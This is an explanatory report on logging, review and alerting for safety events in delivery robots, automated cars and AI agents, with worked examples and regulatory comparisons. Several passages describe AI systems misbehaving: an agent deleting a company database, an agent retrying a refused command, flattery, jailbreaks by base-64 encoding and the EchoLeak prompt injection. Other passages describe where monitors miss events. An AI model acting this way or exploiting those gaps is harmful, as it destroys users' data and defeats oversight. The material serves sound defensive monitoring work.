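# Logging, Log Review and Real-Time Alerts for Safety Events in Deployed Autonomous Systems

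## Events, logs, reviews and alerts: how the parts fit together

Safety monitoring of a deployed autonomous system means recording what the system does, reviewing the records, and alerting people when something dangerous happens. Such systems include delivery robots, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, calling other software or browsing the web. Testing before release cannot cover every situation a system will meet, so its operator learns of many faults only from these records. Other industries have monitored safety this way for decades, with flight recorders in aircraft and alarm panels in chemical plant control rooms.

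A safety event is an occurrence that caused harm, nearly caused harm, or shows that a protection against harm failed or was breached. A robot knocking a person over is one example. If the robot stops just short of the person, the event is a near miss, meaning a safety event that could have caused harm but did not. The definition also covers an emergency stop button found disconnected at the morning check, or an AI agent that opens files outside its permissions but does nothing with them.

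### The four parts

A continuous log runs all the time and records a little about everything. For a robot, it might hold position, speed, battery charge and software version, each stored once a second, a recording rate of 1 hertz (Hz). For an AI agent, it would hold each command, its time and its result. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running large online services, lists several forms of such data, including plain text, numerical measurements and traces that follow one request across many machines. For basic needs, it favours measurements and structured event logs, in which every entry has the same fields.

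The thin log is rarely enough to reconstruct a collision. Investigators want camera images and raw distance readings, but storing these around the clock for a whole fleet is expensive. Machines therefore commonly hold only the most recent detailed data in memory, overwriting it continually until a trigger fires. A trigger is a condition, such as hard braking, that makes the system write an event record or save detailed data. If an event matches no trigger, only the thin log remains.

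In a scheduled review, a person or a second system reads the records at set times. The review interval is the time between reviews, and the review sample is the share of records read, chosen at random or by risk. Review is meant to catch events that nobody thought to write a trigger for and patterns that appear only across multiple records.

An alert is a message sent as an event happens to get someone to act. A page is an alert that interrupts the person on call at any hour. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes a page as a heavy demand on someone's time, because it interrupts their work or sleep, and warns that people who get too many pages begin to skim or ignore them. Alert fatigue is the slower, weaker or missing response that follows many needless alerts.

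Safety logs need scheduled review, unlike the logs of most online services. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering recognises three outputs of monitoring: alerts, which need action immediately; tickets, which need action within days; and logs, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. That is reasonable for a website, where a serious fault usually shows up as failed requests, but a gradual loss of safety may not prompt anyone to read the logs until someone is hurt.

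### Two invented examples

Two invented operations supply the numbers for the calculations from here on. Neither describes a real company.

- A fleet of 200 delivery robots, each running 8 hours a day, which makes 1,600 robot-hours a day.
- A service with 20,000 AI agent sessions a day, a session being one task from the user's request to the agent's last action. One session in 10,000 contains a serious violation, such as deleting data that the agent had no permission to touch.

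The agent service therefore has about two serious violations a day among 20,000 sessions. At five minutes per session, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours a day, the full working day of more than 200 people. Software has to do most of the searching, and two measures describe how well it does this. Precision is the share of alerts that are about real events. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alert or turn up in review. If the software raises 40 alerts in a day and only one is about a real violation, precision is 2.5%. Recall is 50% if review doesn't find the other violation.

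### The timing rule

Whether an alert or a review can prevent harm depends on a comparison of times:

*time to detect + time to judge + time to act < time to harm*

Timing starts when the fault or dangerous situation begins. Detection includes any wait for the next sensor reading or scheduled review. Judging means deciding whether the event is real and what to do about it. Acting ends when the robot has stopped or the agent has lost its access, which can be well after someone gives the command.

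Several industries have a version of this rule. For road vehicles, the right-hand side is the fault tolerant time interval, which the safety standard ISO 26262 defines as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), a paper on faults in networked devices, splits the left-hand side into a detection interval and a reaction interval, and the reaction must succeed before the fault tolerant time interval ends. The right-hand side is often less certain. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that carmakers can record definitively when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard began.

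Process plants put a person in the middle of the rule. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, break the operator's part into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and require that all of it take less than the process safety time. They estimate that time by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the danger point by the speed at which the measurement moves:

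*process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change*

In one of their cases, a distillation column has an alarm at 0.9 bar and a pressure limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have just under nine minutes (4.4 ÷ 0.5) before it reached the limit. The industry guideline they follow recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safety barrier. When they simulated three faults in the column, the available time was well below that minimum in all three, and they concluded that an alarm could not serve as an independent layer of protection against any of them.

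The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an alarm that a plant relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident as a chain. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the chain includes the sensor, the device that sounds the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out that response. If the operator is out of the room, or a valve at the end of the chain is stuck, the alarm does not reduce the risk.

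Detection can use up the time available to respond before anyone is alerted. *Technical-Report* (2023) covers vehicles that hand control to a trusted backup when risk rises. In one of its examples, a monitor that samples a quarter as often may miss the rise and start the backup too late. A sensor that stops sending data is a separate problem, because a program that waits for input may wait indefinitely. In an emergency braking example, *Maxwait* (2026) runs the check from a timer, so that a missing laser or radar reading is detected within a bounded time.

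### A fast hazard and a slow one

Suppose one of the 200 robots is moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, when a pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead. The robot would reach the pedestrian in two seconds. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, and the software needs three of them to confirm the detection, which takes 0.3 seconds. A fixed rule then triggers the brakes almost instantly, and braking takes one more second. The robot stops after 1.3 seconds, having travelled 1.2 metres.

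The response is slower if a person has to act on the alert. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) gives about 1.8 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a visual warning. Detection and reaction together take 2.1 seconds, and the robot reaches the pedestrian before the brakes come on. A remote operator with a network delay and dozens of other robots to watch would be slower still. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes the same problem in cars, which keep moving while the software fails to see an object. Past a certain delay, even full braking comes too late.

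An alert can still come in time for someone already at the controls. The 2018 study injected faults into openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and found average gaps of 2.71 to 6.08 seconds between the first alert and the hazard. After the 1.8 seconds are subtracted, the shortest average gap leaves the driver 0.9 seconds to steer or brake, and some runs will have left less. For the delivery robot, it is sensible to stop automatically and then send an alert, because a robot standing in the road is a new hazard, but one that leaves a person enough time to deal with it, perhaps minutes.

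Software agents can also cause harm quickly. In April 2026, according to its founder Jeremy Crane, the car-rental software company PocketOS lost its production database and the backups stored with it when an AI coding agent ran a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his observation that the cloud provider's interface let one call erase a volume and its backups with no confirmation step. An on-call engineer could not have responded in nine seconds, but a block on the command might have prevented the deletion. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own internal coding agents reviews each interaction within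 30 minutes of its end and alerts staff to suspicious ones. That is fast enough to catch an agent that misbehaves over several sessions, but far too slow to stop a deletion like this one.

A slow hazard poses the opposite problem. Suppose the robot fleet has 14 near misses a week, about one for every 800 robot-hours, and worn brakes increase that number by 10% a week. Suppose also that one injury occurs for every 500 near misses. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The fleet would then reach 500 near misses in about 16 weeks, which gives a rough estimate of the time to harm, although an injury could happen by chance as early as tomorrow.

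An alert for each near miss would not reveal the rise, because each one looks like those before it. The first week's count would not reveal it either, because the expected increase is one or two events, while counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about the square root of their average, or nearly 4 events here. After six weeks the expected count is about 25 a week, which exceeds the old level by almost three times that variation, so a reviewer with a simple chart has a fair chance of noticing. If finding the cause takes another week and replacing the brakes takes four, the total is 11 weeks, within the 16. Software could count the near misses and send a message when the total passes a limit, but someone would first have to think of counting them and would still need to find out why the number rose.

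Google's chapter on distributed systems notes that when readings are taken hours or days apart over months or years, an occasional missed sample will not hide a long-running trend. For slow hazards, gaps in review are therefore a greater concern than gaps in the data, and the safe interval between reviews depends on how fast the problem can grow.

### Predictable and changing environments

How quickly new problems appear depends on where the system works. In a predictable environment, conditions, tasks and software rarely change, so past records are a good guide. In a changing, or dynamic, environment, conditions, tasks, users or software change often, and new kinds of failure keep appearing. To classify an environment, an organisation can look at what changes in the system's surroundings, tasks, users and software.

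A robot on a fixed factory route is near the predictable end. The aisles and the job stay the same from shift to shift, trained staff work around the robot, and updates are rare. An AI agent on the open internet is at the other end. Any website may look different tomorrow, users give the agent tasks that nobody tested, and the company behind its language model may replace the model within months. The 200 delivery robots fall in between because their streets are fixed but the weather, roadworks and crowds change.

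This position can change. Google's introductory chapter attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system, typically new configurations, new features or new kinds of user traffic. This is one company's rule of thumb for online services, so the number may not apply to robots. The reasoning still applies, so a factory robot is in a changing environment for a while after every software update, even if its physical surroundings stay the same.

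### What NIST found about current practice

There is little agreed practice on any of this for AI systems. The most direct evidence is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of an industry and research consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the document also mentions over 250 participants.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

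The result is a list of what practitioners find difficult. It does not test any method, and its quotations come from notes rather than recordings. Because it focuses on generative AI, it is better evidence about the agent service than about the delivery robots.

Participants described a lack of standards for judging monitoring, and several of the papers report the same problem. Participants were often unsure what to measure, and one asked what the plan is after someone detects an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also cite a suggestion from the literature that usable methods may already exist in research under other names. The process industry's alarm guidelines, which include minimum response times, seem to be an example.

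Logging across distributed infrastructure was also difficult. One agent session may involve a model provider, a browser tool and a customer's database, each with its own log, and someone has to combine these logs before a reviewer can follow what happened. When many agents are running, communication delays make it impossible to capture all their states at the same instant. This affects the timing rule because detection may have to wait for the slowest log to arrive.

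The document contains questions about how often to monitor, but no answers. In its section on cadence, participants asked what the right cadence is, whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether monitoring should follow the calendar, events, or both. They also asked how to use monitoring data over long periods instead of incident by incident. One of the papers under review adds the question of when to test a deployed model again, and when to stop. NIST's *New Report*, the web page announcing the publication, includes the right cadence in its short list of open questions.

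## Choosing the events to log and the trigger for each

An organisation can review only what its systems record, so the list of events comes before any choice about storage, review or alerts. Designers get a better list by starting from a harm than by picking the signals that seem important from those the machine already produces. Picking from existing signals usually yields a detailed record of motor current but no record of a pedestrian the robot failed to detect. To start from a harm, designers name it, write down the steps that lead to it, and look for something observable at each step. Fault tree analysis is one formal version of this method, and works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

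### From a hazard to a list of events

For the 200 delivery robots, take the harm to be a robot hitting a pedestrian hard enough to injure them. (The numbers in the table are invented.)

| Step towards the injury | Observable sign | Event to record |
|---|---|---|
| A person comes into the robot's path | Distance and closing speed | Predicted time to collision under 1.5 seconds |
| The software notices the person late | An object that first appears close by | First detection inside the stopping distance |
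| The robot brakes at the last moment | Measured deceleration | Braking above a set limit |
| The brakes respond weakly | Gap between commanded and measured deceleration | Brake shortfall |
| The robot touches the person | Bumper switch, sudden change of speed | Contact |
| The robot blocks the pavement and nobody comes | No movement and no reply from an operator | Two minutes stationary without a reply |

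The second row is the weak one because a robot can record that it detected someone late, but not that it failed to detect them at all. If an undetected pedestrian jumps aside and the robot keeps going, nothing is logged under any row. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report for Britain's transport department on low-speed automated vehicles, notes that cameras identify objects less reliably at under two metres. This is a reason to prefer triggers that need only a distance and a speed over those that require the software to recognise a person.

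For the agent service, the example harm is an agent deleting customer data that it had no permission to touch. The deletion is easy to observe, as a delete command followed by a fall in the number of stored records. To delete the data, the agent needs a credential (a key or password) that works on it, so the first use of a credential that the task did not supply is worth recording. Something must also lead the agent to attempt the deletion, such as an ambiguous request, an error message that the agent misreads, or a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or email for the agent to read). These causes leave weaker signs, perhaps a command in the fetched text or an action unrelated to the task.

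Without a usable backup, data that an agent deletes is lost permanently. PocketOS kept its backups with the data that its agent deleted, a weakness that could have been found long before the deletion. A daily check that a backup exists somewhere the agent cannot reach belongs on the event list, even though it does not monitor the agent's behaviour.

Early signs in a chain of events are more common than late ones but less certain. Chapman calls triggers for early signs leading measures and triggers for late signs lagging measures. A leading measure might be a car preparing its brakes for an emergency stop, even if the full stop never follows, and a lagging measure might be an airbag firing. Lagging measures rarely fire by mistake, but they miss many minor collisions and produce too few records to estimate future risk. A severe crash can also destroy the sensor or the recorder. Chapman recommends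 using both.

### Seven classes of event

Sorting the events into classes shows what a list has left out. The examples below are invented.

| Class | Delivery robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Knocks a person over | Deletes a customer's files |
| Near miss | Stops 20 cm from a child | Sends a delete command that a permission check refuses |
| Leaving permitted conditions or permissions | Drives off its mapped streets | Opens a folder outside its task |
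| Component fault | Laser scanner stops sending data | A filter for malicious instructions crashes |
| Human intervention | Remote operator takes control | User presses stop |
| Change of software or settings | New braking software | New model version or edited instructions |
| Failure of the logging itself | Memory card fills up | One tool's records are missing for part of a session |

This is wider than most definitions of an incident. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count only events that caused harm or could have, and treat the hazardous conditions behind them as a separate category. They found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They write about reporting to outside bodies, where a narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. An internal log needs to include hazardous conditions too,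 because a reviewer who finds a near miss will want to know which fault or software change came before it.

Changes to a system are easy to leave off the list of events to log because nothing has gone wrong when they happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two incidents that were probably caused by a change. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have caused the problem. In May 2025, someone modified the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) of xAI's Grok chatbot, and Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations. If the log records the time and content of each change, a reviewer can check whether the behaviour changed after one of them.

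An event that belongs to two classes should produce two records. Chapman recommends separate triggers for a vehicle leaving its permitted conditions and for the automatic manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. If a robot crosses the edge of its map at 14:02:10 and stops at 14:02:25, the two records show that it drove outside the map for 15 seconds, which a single combined record would not show.

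A failed logger cannot record its own failure. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message that each robot sends to a server at a fixed interval, such as every minute. If two in a row fail to arrive, the server logs the event. For agents, numbering every tool call in sequence makes missing records detectable. For example, if the log goes from call 41 to call 43, a record is missing.

### Kinds of trigger and what each one misses

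The simplest trigger is a threshold on one number, such as deceleration, battery temperature or files deleted per minute. It misses any danger that doesn't affect that number, and the number can also be misleading. Chapman points out that speed above the posted limit is a poor guide to risk where roadworks have changed the limit, or where the safe speed for a bend is well below the limit.

Better numbers combine several measurements. Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

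*time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed*

A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a pedestrian 3 metres away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Chapman lists 17 measures of this kind. One of them, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another entering it. It detects a robot crossing just behind a cyclist, which time to collision can miss because the two were never on course to meet. The right limits differ by vehicle, country and road type, so an operator cannot simply copy a published value.

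A change-of-state trigger fires when something switches from one condition to another, such as when a door opens or an agent gains administrator rights. It needs no tuning, but it misses conditions that were already wrong when the system started, such as an emergency stop button that someone disconnected while the robot was off. Recording every state at start-up, as well as every later change, catches most of these cases.

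Some dangers show only in the order of events. An agent's job may include both reading a password file and posting to an outside website, but doing the first and then the second within ten minutes is worth logging. A rule that matches this sequence can trigger the log entry. Such rules miss any sequence that nobody anticipated, as well as those split across two sessions or across two machines whose clocks disagree.

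Statistical anomaly triggers need no list of bad sequences. Software learns the usual range of behavior, such as 10 to 40 commands a session, and fires on anything far outside it. However, it treats whatever happened during the learning period as normal, including any harm. If it keeps relearning, it can also miss a slow deterioration, such as near misses rising from 14 a week to 25, because each small increase becomes part of the usual range. In a changing environment, it fires constantly on harmless changes. I expect it to be more useful on a factory route than on the open internet, though I infer this from how the method works, not from a trial.

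A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. It can score a camera image or a session transcript, and a language model can do the same from written instructions. No other automatic trigger can detect a violation that shows only in the meaning of the text, such as an agent doing a task that the user never requested. Both miss cases unlike their examples, and both can share the weaknesses of the system they monitor. Ezell and colleagues describe how some models comply with a harmful request once a user encodes it in base-64, a way of writing data as plain characters, because the model does not recognise the request as harmful. A second model reading the transcript might fail in the same way. A new version of the classifier can also suddenly change the number of records, so the version number belongs in each record.

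Last, a person can report an event. For example, a passer-by might call the phone number on the robot, or a user might complain that their files have disappeared. Such a report is often the only trigger when a robot never detected a pedestrian. Wei and Heim call user reports a valuable source of safety information, but found that not all model developers have a channel for them. Chapman warns that reports can be subjective, biased and inconsistent in form, and people can't report events they didn't notice. Reports are far more useful when staff can link them to the log. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI's users can attach a conversation ID to a complaint, which lets staff find the matching records. Similarly, a robot could display its fleet number in large print so that passers-by can include it in a report.

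### Setting a threshold: the braking example

Suppose the robots' braking trigger has two candidate settings. Braking above 3 m/s² happens 0.5 times per robot-hour, and braking above 5 m/s² happens 0.02 times. (Both rates are assumptions.) The fleet runs 1,600 robot-hours a day:

*1,600 × 0.5 = 800 records a day*

*1,600 × 0.02 = 32 records a day*

The stricter setting removes 96% of the records. Most of those will be sharp but harmless stops for dogs and bicycles, though some may be near misses. The fleet has about 14 near misses a week. We assume that 12 of them involve braking above 3 m/s² and 5 involve braking above 5 m/s².

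| | Above 3 m/s² | Above 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Records a week | 5,600 | 224 |
| Near misses among them | 12 | 5 |
| Records per near miss | about 470 | about 45 |
| Recall | 86% | 36% |

With the strict setting, a reviewer reads a tenth as many records for each near miss found, but never sees the other nine. Both settings miss two of the 14 because the robot hardly braked. The trigger measures the robot's response, which is weakest when the robot has failed to detect the danger.

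Worn brakes make this problem worse. If wear limits a robot's braking to 4 m/s², it will never set off the strict 5 m/s² trigger, however close it comes to hitting someone. As brakes wear across the fleet, near misses rise but the trigger fires less often, so the reviewer's chart appears to show an improvement. The brake shortfall event in the first table guards against this.

A similar argument is under way over lorries and buses. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a May 2026 paper from OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers. The two bodies argued that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash, and too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months. They preferred to require a detected collision plus either an airbag-type signal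 or a new independent trigger. Their members would pay for the extra storage, but the argument is sound for recording crashes. It is weaker for learning from near misses, because a trigger that requires a collision would not record them.

A logging trigger can be wider than an alert trigger because a needless record only takes up some storage and perhaps a minute of a reviewer's time, while a needless alert interrupts someone. If all the robots work the same eight hours, 800 alerts a day would mean an interruption every 36 seconds, and even 32 would mean one every 15 minutes. Wide logging also lets an analyst compare settings later. Records of all stops above 3 m/s² can be used to work out what a setting of 4 or 5 would have caught, but records that start at 5 contain no information about milder stops. A sensible compromise is to keep a one-line record of every stop above 3 m/s² and save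 camera images only for those above 5, plus a random sample of the milder stops to check what the stricter setting misses.

### Persistence time and hysteresis

Signals are noisy, so a simple threshold can fire on a single bad reading or fire repeatedly during one event. Requiring the signal to stay beyond the threshold for a set time, called the persistence time, prevents the trigger from firing on a single bad reading. For example, if a wheel hitting a kerb produces a 0.05-second spike, a trigger with a persistence time of 0.2 seconds will not fire.

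The persistence time has to fit the event. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s stops in 0.5 seconds under steady braking at 3 m/s², and in 0.3 seconds at 5 m/s². With a one-second persistence time copied from a car, the robots will never record a hard stop. Very short events need their own trigger. A collision can be as brief as a kerb strike, so the bumper switch should fire immediately. Persistence time also counts towards detection time in the timing rule, which matters if the same trigger stops the robot or alerts a person.

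Hysteresis deals with repeated firing by using two levels, one at which the trigger fires and a lower one at which it resets. For example, a battery with a limit of 60 °C might give readings, taken once a minute, of 59.8, 60.1, 59.9, 60.2, 59.7 and 60.3 °C. A simple threshold fires three times in those six minutes, a rate of 240 times in an eight-hour shift. With a reset level of 57 °C, the trigger fires once and cannot fire again until the battery has cooled below that level.

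The drawback is that two events can merge into one. If the battery cools to 58 °C and then climbs to 75 °C, the system doesn't create a second record, although the second rise is the dangerous one. Storing the peak temperature and end time with each record helps, as does a separate trigger at 70 °C.

An agent's retries need the same treatment. An agent that is refused permission may send the same command 300 times in a few minutes. One record is enough if it includes the count, because trying 300 times to get past a refusal is different from trying once.

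### Three lists in use

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car while a driver remains available to take over. The text, from UNECE (the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe), requires a data storage system that records at least these occurrences:

- activation of the system, and deactivation, with the means the driver used
- a request for the driver to take over, with one of eight reasons, such as a system failure or an unbuckled driver
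- reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the separate crash recorder
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a safe state by itself
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle
- the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing

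Each entry holds the type of occurrence, the reason where one applies, and the date and time, accurate to within a second. The software version at that moment must also be identifiable. A car moving at 30 metres a second covers 30 metres in that one-second margin, so the regulation requires the log to show the order of entries with the same timestamp. The minimum entry has no speed, position or image, so it can show that the driver braked before the collision but not what the driver was braking for. The crash recorder adds measurements of the crash itself.

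The regulation also requires the car to keep a record of the start of a lane change only if something notable follows, such as a collision within 30 seconds or an override within 5 seconds. Even an exact list can leave doubt about which events count. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2023) records a proposal to tie the abandoned lane change to the manoeuvre rather than to the wider lane-change procedure.

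The text sets no minimum storage capacity. The manufacturer documents the capacity, and new entries overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. According to a footnote, a capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of use is under consideration. That is about 14 a day, enough for four drives with three or four entries each.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both require vehicles to carry a data storage system. The two sets of rules are identical but belong to separate international agreements whose memberships only partly overlap. Sources differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption, while The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who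 expected January 2027.

The new system records more than timestamps. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the UN group's advice, which the group later moved into the annexes of the new rules. The advice calls for time-stamped events, including departures from the conditions for which the driving system was designed, and for continuous measurements of the vehicle's motion and sensors around triggers such as collisions. A proposed correction of April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group left near misses to a second phase of work because its members first had to clarify the concepts and what such records would add to safety.

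Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, but for most systems it specifies what the logs are for instead of which events to record. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a minimum list of what to log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

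Article 12 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to apply to most of them from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and the later one for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent service that only books travel would probably fall outside both groups.

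Ezell and colleagues propose a three-part list of information for investigating incidents with AI agents. Activity logs contain every input and output of the model and the software around it, including prompts, fetched web pages, actions and reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). System documentation covers exact versions, settings and a change log. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

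A case study by Ezell and colleagues shows why they ask for so much information. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The researchers could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults need different fixes. The reasoning trace might show which one occurred, though the researchers caution that such traces do not always reflect how a model reached its decision. They base their proposal on cases like this one and did not test whether investigators with the full list find more causes.

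Set against the seven classes, the lists have different gaps:

| Class | UN Regulation 157 | AI Act, Article 12 | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Detected collisions | Situations that may present a risk | Visible in the activity log |
| Near miss | Only with an emergency manoeuvre or another listed event | As above | Visible in the activity log |
| Leaving permitted conditions or permissions | Only through a takeover request or another listed event | As above | Actions and access to tools |
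| Component fault | Severe failures | As above | Tool errors and component logs |
| Human intervention | Overrides, by type | Only checks of biometric matches | User prompts |
| Change of software or settings | Version at each event | Substantial modification | Change log |
| Failure of the logging itself | Storage system must signal that it is working | Not named | Not named |

The UN list, with near misses and departures from the map added, is a good starting point for the delivery robots because a vehicle has a small number of functions that engineers can name in advance. Nobody can do that for an agent with a web browser, so the agent service needs to record whole sessions. It also needs triggers. Without them, the two serious violations a day would go unnoticed among 20,000 recorded sessions until someone complained.

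### Human takeovers as a measure of safety

The log should include every takeover, but it is harder to say whether the number of takeovers measures safety. California has the longest public record on this question. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off because the technology has failed, or when the test driver must take control immediately to keep the car operating safely.

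Counting takeovers is reasonable because they are far more common than crashes, so a trend appears sooner. They also record when a person judged that something was wrong, even if the sensors missed the danger. Chapman includes counts of overrides by passengers and remote operators among the recommended measures for low-speed vehicles.

The number of takeovers depends on the operators as much as on the machine. Suppose the robot company tells its remote operators to step in earlier, and takeovers rise from 20 to 60 a week while near misses fall from 14 to 8. The pavement has become safer, but someone judging by takeovers alone would conclude that the robots had become three times worse. The number also depends on the route, since a car on empty suburban roads needs less help than one in a city centre. Companies also have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder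 of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that takeover figures do not show whether a car is ready for commercial service. His objection is valid, although he had a commercial interest in making it.

Publishing disengagement counts as a ranking adds a worse problem, because it gives a company a reason to tell its safety drivers to wait before taking over. The measure also stops working when there is no driver in the car, because a driverless vehicle that blocks a junction for ten minutes may have no disengagement to report.

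The department's proposed revision of its rules, published in April 2025, put more emphasis on system failures that affect driving and on immobilised vehicles. From July 2026, a separate state law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice does not depend on the company's judgement, but an officer has to be there to see the violation.

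The takeover rate is informative for an operator's own use as long as the routes, the instructions to staff and the software stay the same. A better but more laborious measure is the number of takeovers that would have ended in a collision without the human's action, which engineers count by replaying each takeover in simulation. Agent services can more simply ask users why they pressed stop, since many will only have changed their minds.

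## How densely to record and how long to keep the records

Engineers can replay a takeover in simulation only if the robot recorded its surroundings often enough to reconstruct them. Recording more often makes the reconstruction more accurate but fills storage faster, so an operator has to choose a rate for each signal, decide which moments to keep in full detail, and set a date for deleting the rest.

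### Choosing the recording rate

The recording rate should follow from the fastest change that matters. For a moving machine, a simple starting point is how far it travels between readings:

*distance between readings = speed ÷ recording rate*

A car at 15 metres a second moves 7.5 metres between readings at 2 Hz, and 1.5 metres at 10 Hz. At 2 Hz, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the driver braked before a pedestrian crossing or on it. A delivery robot at 1.5 metres a second moves only 15 centimetres between readings at 10 Hz.

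Short events need a higher recording rate than distance alone suggests. A robot's hard stop lasts 0.3 seconds, so a 1 Hz log has a 30% chance of containing a reading from it, while a 10 Hz log will contain about three. A bumper contact lasting 0.05 seconds needs 20 Hz for a single reading and 100 Hz for five, which is about the minimum for seeing how the force rose and fell.

When a system records a fast, repeated change too slowly, the log can show a slower change or none at all. This is called aliasing. If a loose wheel shakes a robot ten times a second, a log recorded at exactly 10 Hz shows a flat line, because every reading falls at the same point in the shake. At 9 Hz, the log shows a false, slower sway that repeats once a second.

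To avoid this, the recording rate must be more than twice the frequency of the fastest change in the signal, and engineers often record at five or ten times that frequency to see the signal's shape. If that would take too much space, the robot can read the sensor at 100 Hz and store only the lowest, highest and average values for each second, which replaces a hundred numbers with three. The log still shows that a violent shake occurred, but not its rhythm. Battery temperature changes so slowly that one reading every ten seconds is enough.

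### The US rule on crash recorders

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few signals from just before and during a crash. In the United States, the regulation 49 CFR Part 563 sets what these recorders must store. From 2006, it required five seconds of pre-crash data at 2 Hz. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), raised this to 20 seconds at 10 Hz, which increases the number of readings per signal from about 10 to about 200. The change applies to speed, accelerator and brake, which every recorder must store, and to four signals that some recorders add, including steering.

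The longer window comes from a study Virginia Tech did for the agency. In the first phase, researchers estimated from a crash database that a five-second record missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. In the second phase, they used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long the relevant actions take. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder would need 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes, 6 seconds for drifting out of a lane, and between 16 and 18.6 seconds for intersections, depending on their width. NHTSA acknowledges that 12.3 seconds would have been enough without the intersection cases.

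The higher rate is meant to capture actions that can happen between two readings at 2 Hz, such as anti-lock braking or a driver pressing the wrong pedal. It also makes it easier to tell whether the driver steered or braked first.

Carmakers originally had to comply by 1 September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published that May, replaced this date with a gradual schedule. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three-quarters from 2030, and all from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

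The two sides disagreed about how hard the change would be. Suppliers said that longer recordings take longer to save, so the recorder may need larger capacitors (components that store electricity) to finish saving after a crash cuts the power. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that manufacturers needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle but still agreed to the delay, partly because the rule applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, so a manufacturer that could not comply in time might have switched its recorders off.

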